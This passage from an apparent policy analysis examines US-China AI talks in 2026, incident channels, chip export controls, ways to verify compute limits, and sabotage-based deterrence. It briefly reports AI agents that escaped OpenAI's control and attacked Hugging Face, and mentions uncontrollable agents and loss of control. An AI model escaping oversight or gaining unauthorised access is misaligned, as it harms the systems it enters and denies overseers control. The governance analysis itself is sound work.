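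A government can mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack by another country. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not know at first what its agents were doing, so Washington could not honestly have given such an assurance then.

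Even a proposal to slow AI development can look like an attempt to help a rival. In September Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither suspicion was absurd, because a slowdown could favour either country depending on its terms.

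### Why a leader and a follower both refuse a freeze

The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that this makes any talks on cooperation harder. A freeze at today's levels would keep China in second place, but if the freeze began only after China caught up, the United States would have lost its lead.

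Suppose the leader in the worked example puts its chance of winning a race at 70 per cent and the follower puts its own at 40 per cent. One of them must be too optimistic, but each acts on its own estimate. Suppose also that both race if either refuses a freeze. If the freeze preserves the present gap and is worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower, the follower prefers to race unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 7 per cent. If the freeze lets the follower catch up first and is worth 0.5 to each, the leader prefers to race unless it puts the risk above about 4 per cent.

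At any risk above about 1 per cent, some division of the benefits would satisfy both governments, so optimism alone does not rule out a deal. But technological positions are hard to divide. A lead in AI either survives the freeze or doesn't, so the governments can't settle on any share they like, as they could with a sum of money.

Rival governments may also never want to stop at the same time. A country whose lead is growing expects better terms next year, and so does one that thinks it is catching up. Confidence can still make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China. But talks leave that lead intact, and Chan thought a grand bargain or arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

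### Growth, voters and industry

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Growth is a weaker reason to race than it sounds. One percentage point of growth for one year is worth about $300 billion to an economy the size of America's. When American agencies judge safety rules, they value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $340 billion. Agencies designed this method for car safety and clean air, and it may not extend to extinction. But a government that applied it would give up a percentage point of growth to delay AI by a year if it thought the delay would reduce the risk by at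 least that much.

Governments don't reason this way about AI, partly because the people who would lose from a slowdown know who they are and can complain immediately, while those who would benefit would never learn that a catastrophe had been averted. A president who slowed AI would also face weaker economic figures at the next election.

Voters are now pushing for restraint too. In the November midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. After the elections and a series of technology outages that led him to replace his cyber director, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ describes this as a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. In the same briefing,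 he promised to keep building data centres. Most opposition to them concerns noise and pollution, so it is weak evidence that voters would reward him for reducing the risk of extinction.

Industry has influenced American policy most visibly over chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have both favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more wary. Chinese chipmakers also have a stake in the policy, because every American restriction on Nvidia protects them from their strongest competitor. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

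### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described "constructive exchanges" and confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The governments published few details. They did have a specific concern, because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both countries in April.

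Some Americans wanted the talks for reasons that had little to do with shared danger. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing. She argued that talking to the Chinese shows Washington where they are going and where they are vulnerable, and asked whether the United States wanted to give up learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read her remarks would have good reason to share little in the talks.

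Trade negotiators run the dialogue. Diplomats and science officials handled the two countries' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, but Fudan University, in Shanghai, notes that AI now falls mainly to the trade teams because they meet often and have a stable channel. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round just before Xi's state visit in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. The arrangement keeps officials talking, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs, soybeans and chip sales. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could well collapse too.

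Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
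| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), except for the last entry, which comes from a separate ministry statement reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In that statement, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had adopted Trump's term.

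The two texts are nearly identical in substance, and neither commits anyone to build less, test more or disclose anything in particular. AI is seventh in the Chinese side's list of eight items, just ahead of the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Elsewhere, the governments describe the aims of the talks differently. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's list of possible topics began with AI agents that nobody can control, the topic closest to loss of control, and went on to cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups.

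### What an incident channel would need

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

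Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to tell each other. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident OpenAI hasn't reported. Some on the Chinese side want firm rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks first define "major risk" and serious loss of control. The talks would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report.

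A working channel would ease one part of the security dilemma, because a government whose AI agents had escaped could say so before the other retaliated. But that government would be admitting poor security and perhaps revealing how capable its systems were, and it would have to do this often enough for the other side to believe it in a crisis. The channel would also not slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the September summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. McGuire thinks the present relationship may not allow much more than this.

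### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions.

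The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The White House had put a narrower commitment in writing in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

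Bessent's own descriptions also differ. "Any military decisions" would cover a ship's missile defences, which may have only seconds to fire. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which would not cover such defences. He did not say what a person has to do to be involved, so an officer could qualify by studying each target or by approving a list of 500 in a minute. An army could follow even the strictest version of the rule while its country raced to superintelligence, because the rule concerns how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. Bessent made a similar point when he said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

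Trump's "joint guardrails" might go further. He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has not said what the regulations would contain or when negotiations would start.

The exchange promised for November was a separate meeting. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggested on 24 November that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In Taiwan, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or what it produced. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

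### Export controls and rival plans for governance

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip that Chinese firms can buy, and only under licence. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

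The American government argues that its lead in AI protects the country, and that it can talk to China about accidents without giving up any of that lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump has doubts about how much chip export controls achieve. He told reporters that he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept selling it none, but that if America didn't sell them, "they'll make them themselves".

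The controls give American companies a longer lead and so more room to be careful, which is Amodei's argument for them. But China is unlikely to treat a country that restricts its computing power as a partner in safety, and it has less reason to accept a freeze while the restrictions are holding it back. The controls would be more useful for reaching an agreement if Washington were willing to trade some of them for Chinese restraint. Trump hasn't proposed that, and Congress might resist it.

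China argues that AI should serve everyone and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing it. Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to that end. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. This position suits China as the country second to the United States in AI. It has broad support in the General Assembly but is short of advanced chips, and its open models attract countries that can't afford American ones. China may still be sincere. The Chinese texts from September and Shenzhen contain no limit on how capable a model may become.

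China also regulates AI more heavily at home than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns the chatbot's answers about politics. As a result, China has officials who know the industry and are used to making companies wait, which would help it carry out an agreement. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a more capable model and use it internally without going through the same process.

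### RAND's exercises

Public statements reveal little about how officials would choose in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes "Two Moonshots", an exercise that RAND ran six times to study those choices. Participants acted as senior officials advising the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

The participants first learned from the intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company claimed that it had reached AGI and asked the government for support. The participants had to decide whether to believe each claim, and many of them concluded that the government needed people who could judge such claims quickly.

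Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. They often suggested investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for American companies. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even where it could make conflict with China more likely.

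The models of racing predict this, but the exercises are poor evidence of what governments would do. RAND's summary does not identify the participants or count how many favoured each course, so we can't tell which view was more common. None of the participants had to answer to voters or shareholders. Most importantly, the organisers had decided in advance that China would race. The participants could recommend an understanding with Beijing, but no Chinese team was there to accept or refuse it. A scenario that opened with a Chinese offer to slow down might have produced quite different advice.

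### What other states can change

In late 2026 Britain's prime minister called for a global pact on AI. The United States has ruled out global regulation for now, and a pact without the United States and China would not cover the companies that build the leading models. Britain can still help by hosting talks and giving technical advice, as it did at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others, which was to begin in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military uses, which leaves out much of what the United States and China fear from each other. The panel could reduce disagreement about the size of the risk, because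 Chinese and American officials might both give some weight to a panel that included scientists from each country.

Middle powers, states with some influence but no frontier AI industry, have more power over sales than over development. The European Union requires companies that sell the most capable models there to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that wants European customers has to comply wherever it is based, although the rules do less to restrain models it uses only internally. American states have similar influence. Several of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, and state senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that California could start cooperating while Washington moved slowly.

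Countries that make chip equipment or host data centres could help slow AI development, as Malaysia did when its export permits reduced shipments of servers to China. But Malaysia was responding to American pressure, and it would be much harder for such a country to act against Washington's wishes. These countries' influence may also be shrinking. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, fewer of the most important computers will be outside the United States and China.

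## Checking that the other side complies

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop training more capable models, neither would stop unless it could see that the other had stopped too. In the worked example, at a 15 per cent risk, a state has to be about 63 per cent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. A state that put the chance at 50 per cent would therefore keep racing, even if its rival sincerely intended to pause.

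Even imperfect verification can supply the missing confidence. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival 60 per cent of the time and would never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises from 50 to 71 per cent, which is enough. But the rival has to let them inspect, and it may have good reasons to refuse even if it is complying.

### What an inspection gives away

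Rivals that limited their weapons equally could save money without changing the balance between them, yet the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for the shortage of such agreements, because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors also see things other than what they came to check, so those who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

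An agreement therefore has to let the inspecting side see enough to catch cheating in time, but not so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though each would prefer a deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that secretly arms succeeds in each period with probability *s*. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability *d*. Let *t* be the cheater's gain from success divided by the total that the agreement saves both sides. If the attempt itself costs almost nothing, the agreement can hold only when

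*s* + *d*(1 − *s*) ≥ *st*.

If *t* is 4 and *s* is 10 per cent, inspectors have to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If *s* rises to 20 per cent, they have to catch at least three quarters. Automated AI research could raise *s* by letting a cheater finish sooner, and the same agreement would then need closer inspection.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict between openness and security in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The superpowers accepted inspections when they thought these would reveal little beyond whether they were complying,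 as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. This timing fits the argument of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarized by New Books Network, that changes of leadership can make arms control possible.

Iraq is the most worrying case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. A government with nothing to hide about AI could also obstruct inspections if it feared they would be used against it.

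The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows the problem is common, but not that it was always decisive. Some earlier researchers put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians who distrust a rival can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them would reveal too much.

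### Whether AI is in the dead zone

The conflict is worst when a banned activity looks like a permitted one and takes place beside other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) developed this idea in *Dual Use Deception* by comparing how easily observers could tell military from civilian uses of the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. In the Perry World House volume, they use it to explain why they place AI in the "dead zone". An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's armed forces, but one checking an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for its use. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

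One proposal is an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government customers, much as the American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost it $600 million a year. This could make military competition easier to observe, but a company could follow all these rules and still build an uncontrollable civilian model.

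Vaynman and Volpe also say that their cartel could work only if a secret advantage would be short-lived and limited, and if the first country to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Those conditions rule out the situation that advocates of a superintelligence agreement fear most.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), questions whether inspectors need to see the secrets. A computer that both sides had secured could run agreed tests on a model and release only a pass or a fail. This matters because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. Whether AI belongs in the dead zone therefore depends partly on whether engineers can build such a computer, which is not yet known.

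### From chip factories to ideas

Checks become harder as they move from large physical objects to work that a few people can do on a few computers.

| What to check | Who observes it, and how | What it proves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Inspectors at factories follow chips and record their owners | How many new chips exist and where they went | Feasible now if manufacturers and governments cooperate |
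| Large data centres | Governments use satellites, and power companies share records | That a site exists and roughly how large it is | Works now for large sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors use devices in or beside the chips | What declared chips were doing | Parts exist, but no complete and tested system |
| Internal use of models | Inspectors use similar devices, and evaluators work inside companies | What companies do with unreleased models | Early trials, with incomplete access |
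| Algorithmic research | Whistleblowers, interviewers and intelligence agencies look for banned projects | Sometimes that a project exists, rarely that none does | Mostly proposals |

Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track. The paper considers this technically sufficient today, but it doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China is trying to build its own chip supply, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

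Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Ownership records also don't show what anyone is doing with a chip.

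Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre in its test sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to search. Deliberate concealment makes sites even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out.

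A state that declared its data centres would also be telling its rivals where to attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what those chips are doing. Baker and colleagues break this into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers have described their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A party that cheats will usually exploit whichever of these checks is weakest, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if hidden data centres are easy to build.

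Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. Three are technical:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, while inspectors rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match and the total adds up

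The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, all of which depend on people. If six independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 98 per cent of the time. In practice a single flaw could defeat several layers at once, so the true figure would be lower.

Governments could soon start using the three human layers, which have worked before. The United States learned of some of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But governments can't count on defections, and whistleblowing is more dangerous in some countries than in others.

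The technical layers are less ready. Some chips already have relevant security features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a small trial with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could probably get around these layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Researchers have since produced more designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a group of chips at its connection to the outside world. This would remove the need to trust each chip, but it would not reveal undeclared chips.

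A halt is easier to verify than a slower pace because inspectors can confirm that the power is off instead of having to distinguish allowed from forbidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback when other monitoring leaves doubts. But a shutdown also prevents the chips from doing permitted work, such as answering customers' questions.

A company's internal use of its models is harder to monitor than training, because the same chips can serve customers or run AI systems that help build the next model. Testing public products reveals nothing about internal use. Baker and colleagues expect that sensors and staff reports would miss small-scale use of a powerful model, but that devices that record the chips' work in detail might catch it. Those devices also need the most development and have the closest access to a company's secrets.

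Research on algorithms leaves the least physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including ways to look for secret projects and to monitor organisations that have declared high-risk work. It ranks them by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, so the list is a research agenda rather than a tested system. Large experiments need many chips, which inspectors could monitor, but an idea can fit in a notebook. Inspectors who questioned researchers closely enough to find a forbidden idea would probably also learn valuable permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman expect no agreement in that situation.

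### Chips that report on themselves

One proposal is to build compliance checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and block forbidden work. Because the processor would reveal only whether the chip had followed the rules, it could protect the owner's models and data.

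Each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the processor's design. Doubt would be reasonable, since people have long suspected America's National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. The rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own processor and have the chip lock if the two processors gave different results. An international body would also watch production and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in a thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and better than 99 per cent if there were 5,000. Sampling therefore works best against violations that need many chips.

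Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard two rival powers would require. Existing chips would lack it, so governments would have to register and monitor them by other means until new hardware replaced them.

### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state would gain by breaking an agreement that relied on these devices. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Winning a race is worth *v*. If one state cheats, the other eventually notices and a race follows, with probability *p* of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the cheater wins with probability *w*. Cheating is worth *v*(1 − *p*)*w*, so the agreement is stable when

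*w* < 1/(*v*(1 − *p*)).

They suggest that *v* is at most 1.5 and *p* at least 10 per cent. With exactly those values, cheating pays only if *w* is above 74 per cent, which means odds of nearly 3 to 1 in the cheater's favour. Fast detection keeps *w* close to 50 per cent, because the other side can start racing before the cheater has built much of a lead. The result depends heavily on *v*:

| Value of winning | Cheating pays above this chance of winning if *p* = 5% | If *p* = 10% | If *p* = 30% |
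|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Never |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

If winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, a state would cheat even if its rival noticed immediately. Aarne and Petrie give a rule for how high the danger must be for cheating never to be worthwhile, but it does not follow from their inequality. If winning is worth *v* times as much as the agreement, the danger *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*v*. When *v* is 1.5, that threshold is 33 per cent, not the 67 per cent their rule gives.

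The values are judgements. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that always want more and states that mainly want to keep what they have. They started from a median estimate of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and raised it to 10 per cent because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. They say it "seems plausible" that their devices would keep a cheater's odds below 3 to 1, but they don't estimate how long detection would take.

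They also admit that a state would probably rather lose to people than be destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 74 to 61 per cent, because the state loses less if its attempt to cheat fails.

By the same reasoning, a pause is more likely to hold in the worked example. The example assumed that a state racing alone always won, so no pause could hold at 5 per cent risk. If the rival can notice and respond, cheating is worth 0.95*w* − 0.2, while keeping the pause is worth 0.5. Cheating is then the better choice only if *w* is above 74 per cent, which happens to match Aarne and Petrie's figure. If detection is so fast that the cheater gains no lead, the pause holds at any risk above zero. Good verification can therefore make up for leaders' doubts about the danger. This depends on the example's assumption that an even race, if it ends safely, is worth no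 more to a state than a pause. A government that expected large economic benefits from racing would be harder to persuade to pause.

A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join an agreement. With *v* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 per cent, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at 1.08 and the agreement at 1, so it would refuse. A modest concession from the other side would change its mind.

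Devices that block forbidden work are not necessarily safer than devices that only report it. If the devices only report, both sides' chips can still do the work, so a state that cheats loses most of its advantage as soon as the other side finds out, although the race that follows could be very fast. If the devices block the work and one state finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain locked. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make governments reluctant to accept hardware enforcement.

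### Better algorithms, hidden sites and the time to build

Limits on computing power become harder to enforce as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Suppose a hidden site had 10,000 H100 chips, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The site would reach the lowest limit in three days, a limit of 10²⁵ in a month, and the highest in about eight years. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce today. But if the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years the site could train in one year a system that would take it eight years to train today.

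Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement of this kind can prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against systems that will later become widely available. Governments could give people more time to prepare by limiting chip production and the largest algorithmic experiments, though limits on research are among the hardest to check.

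Tracking new chips would make hidden sites less of a problem over time. If it worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. But their first search would have to be good, and it would come when the two sides trusted each other least. There are also possible sites that few people have studied, such as underwater data centers. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training requires, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

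Building the verification system may take longer than leaders are willing to wait. Governments that wanted an agreement in early 2027 would have satellites, factory records, intelligence agencies and whatever inspectors they could train in time. With these, they could check compliance with a simple rule, such as switching off the largest training sites, much better than with a detailed rule about how fast each company may improve its models. But companies and governments would have to give up more under the simple rule.

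## Threats, payments and treaty terms that could make cooperation stable

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival is cheating, but that alone doesn't remove the rival's incentive to cheat. To change the incentives, governments can penalise racing, pay for restraint, or protect a country that slows down before its rival does.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 if both pace, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it paces alone. In the table, one of these payoffs at a time changes by 1.5 points for both sides.

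| Measure | Entry that changes | New value | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for racing alone | 4 | 2.5 | Stag hunt |
| Payment for pacing together | 3 | 4.5 | Stag hunt |
| Protection for pacing alone | 1 | 2.5 | Chicken |

With the penalty or the payment, a side should pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Protection alone produces a game of chicken, because each side can now tolerate being the only one to slow down but would still rather be the only one to race. Protection works much better when combined with another measure. If racing alone and pacing alone are both worth 2.5, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither side has to trust the other.

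Within a country, the government can impose the penalty or make the payment, but the United States and China would have to penalize or pay each other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

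The threat begins with a state spying on its rival to learn what to attack. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the rival's training runs. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centres over the internet and, as a last resort, with missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the chip supply chain to the list of targets. It also notes that a state might attack because it expected its rival to lose control of an AI, so the threat could discourage careless projects as well as ambitious ones. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's AI projects.

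The threat of sabotage can deter some states that the threat of a renewed race cannot. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that would rather race has no reason to fear a renewed race, but it would fear losing its data centres.

But sabotage deters a state from racing only if a successful attack would leave that state worse off than a mutual pause. In the worked example, at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.75 and a mutual pause 0.5. If a successful attack merely returned both states to the pause, a state would lose nothing by trying to race. If the attack also destroys equipment worth 0.1 to the racer, racing is worse than pausing on average only when the attack has a better than 71 per cent chance of succeeding. If the equipment is worth 0.25, that threshold falls to 50 per cent.

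The racer must also believe that its rival would go through with the attack. Suppose an attack always works but might start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. A state whose rival is racing could attack or join the race. With the payoffs of the worked example, attacking is better only if the chance of war is lower than the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent would therefore not accept a 3 per cent risk of war. A government too far behind to join the race would have more reason to attack, and at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe it would accept up to about a 16 per cent chance of war. The threat is therefore most believable when the state making it expects to lose the race, which is also when a crisis would be most dangerous.

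*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a rival's nuclear programme. They are weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage deters, since all three countries went ahead with their programmes and North Korea still built its bombs. None of the three could have hurt its attacker as badly as the United States and China could hurt each other.

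### Triggers, escalation and hidden projects

Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect missiles in flight. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a related plan, compares the situation with AI to relying on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, as the only way to tell whether a missile has been launched.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that pauses may be attacked anyway. Suppose an attack destroys equipment worth 0.25 and a state that races has a 60 per cent chance of being attacked. Racing is then worth 0.45, and pausing is better only if a state that keeps the pause has less than a 20 per cent chance of being attacked by mistake.

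Escalation is a danger even if the first attack is justified. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, points out that the victim of a missile strike would know what had happened, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. A state that could not tell who had attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country, and one that expected to escape blame might attack a rival that was complying with the agreement.

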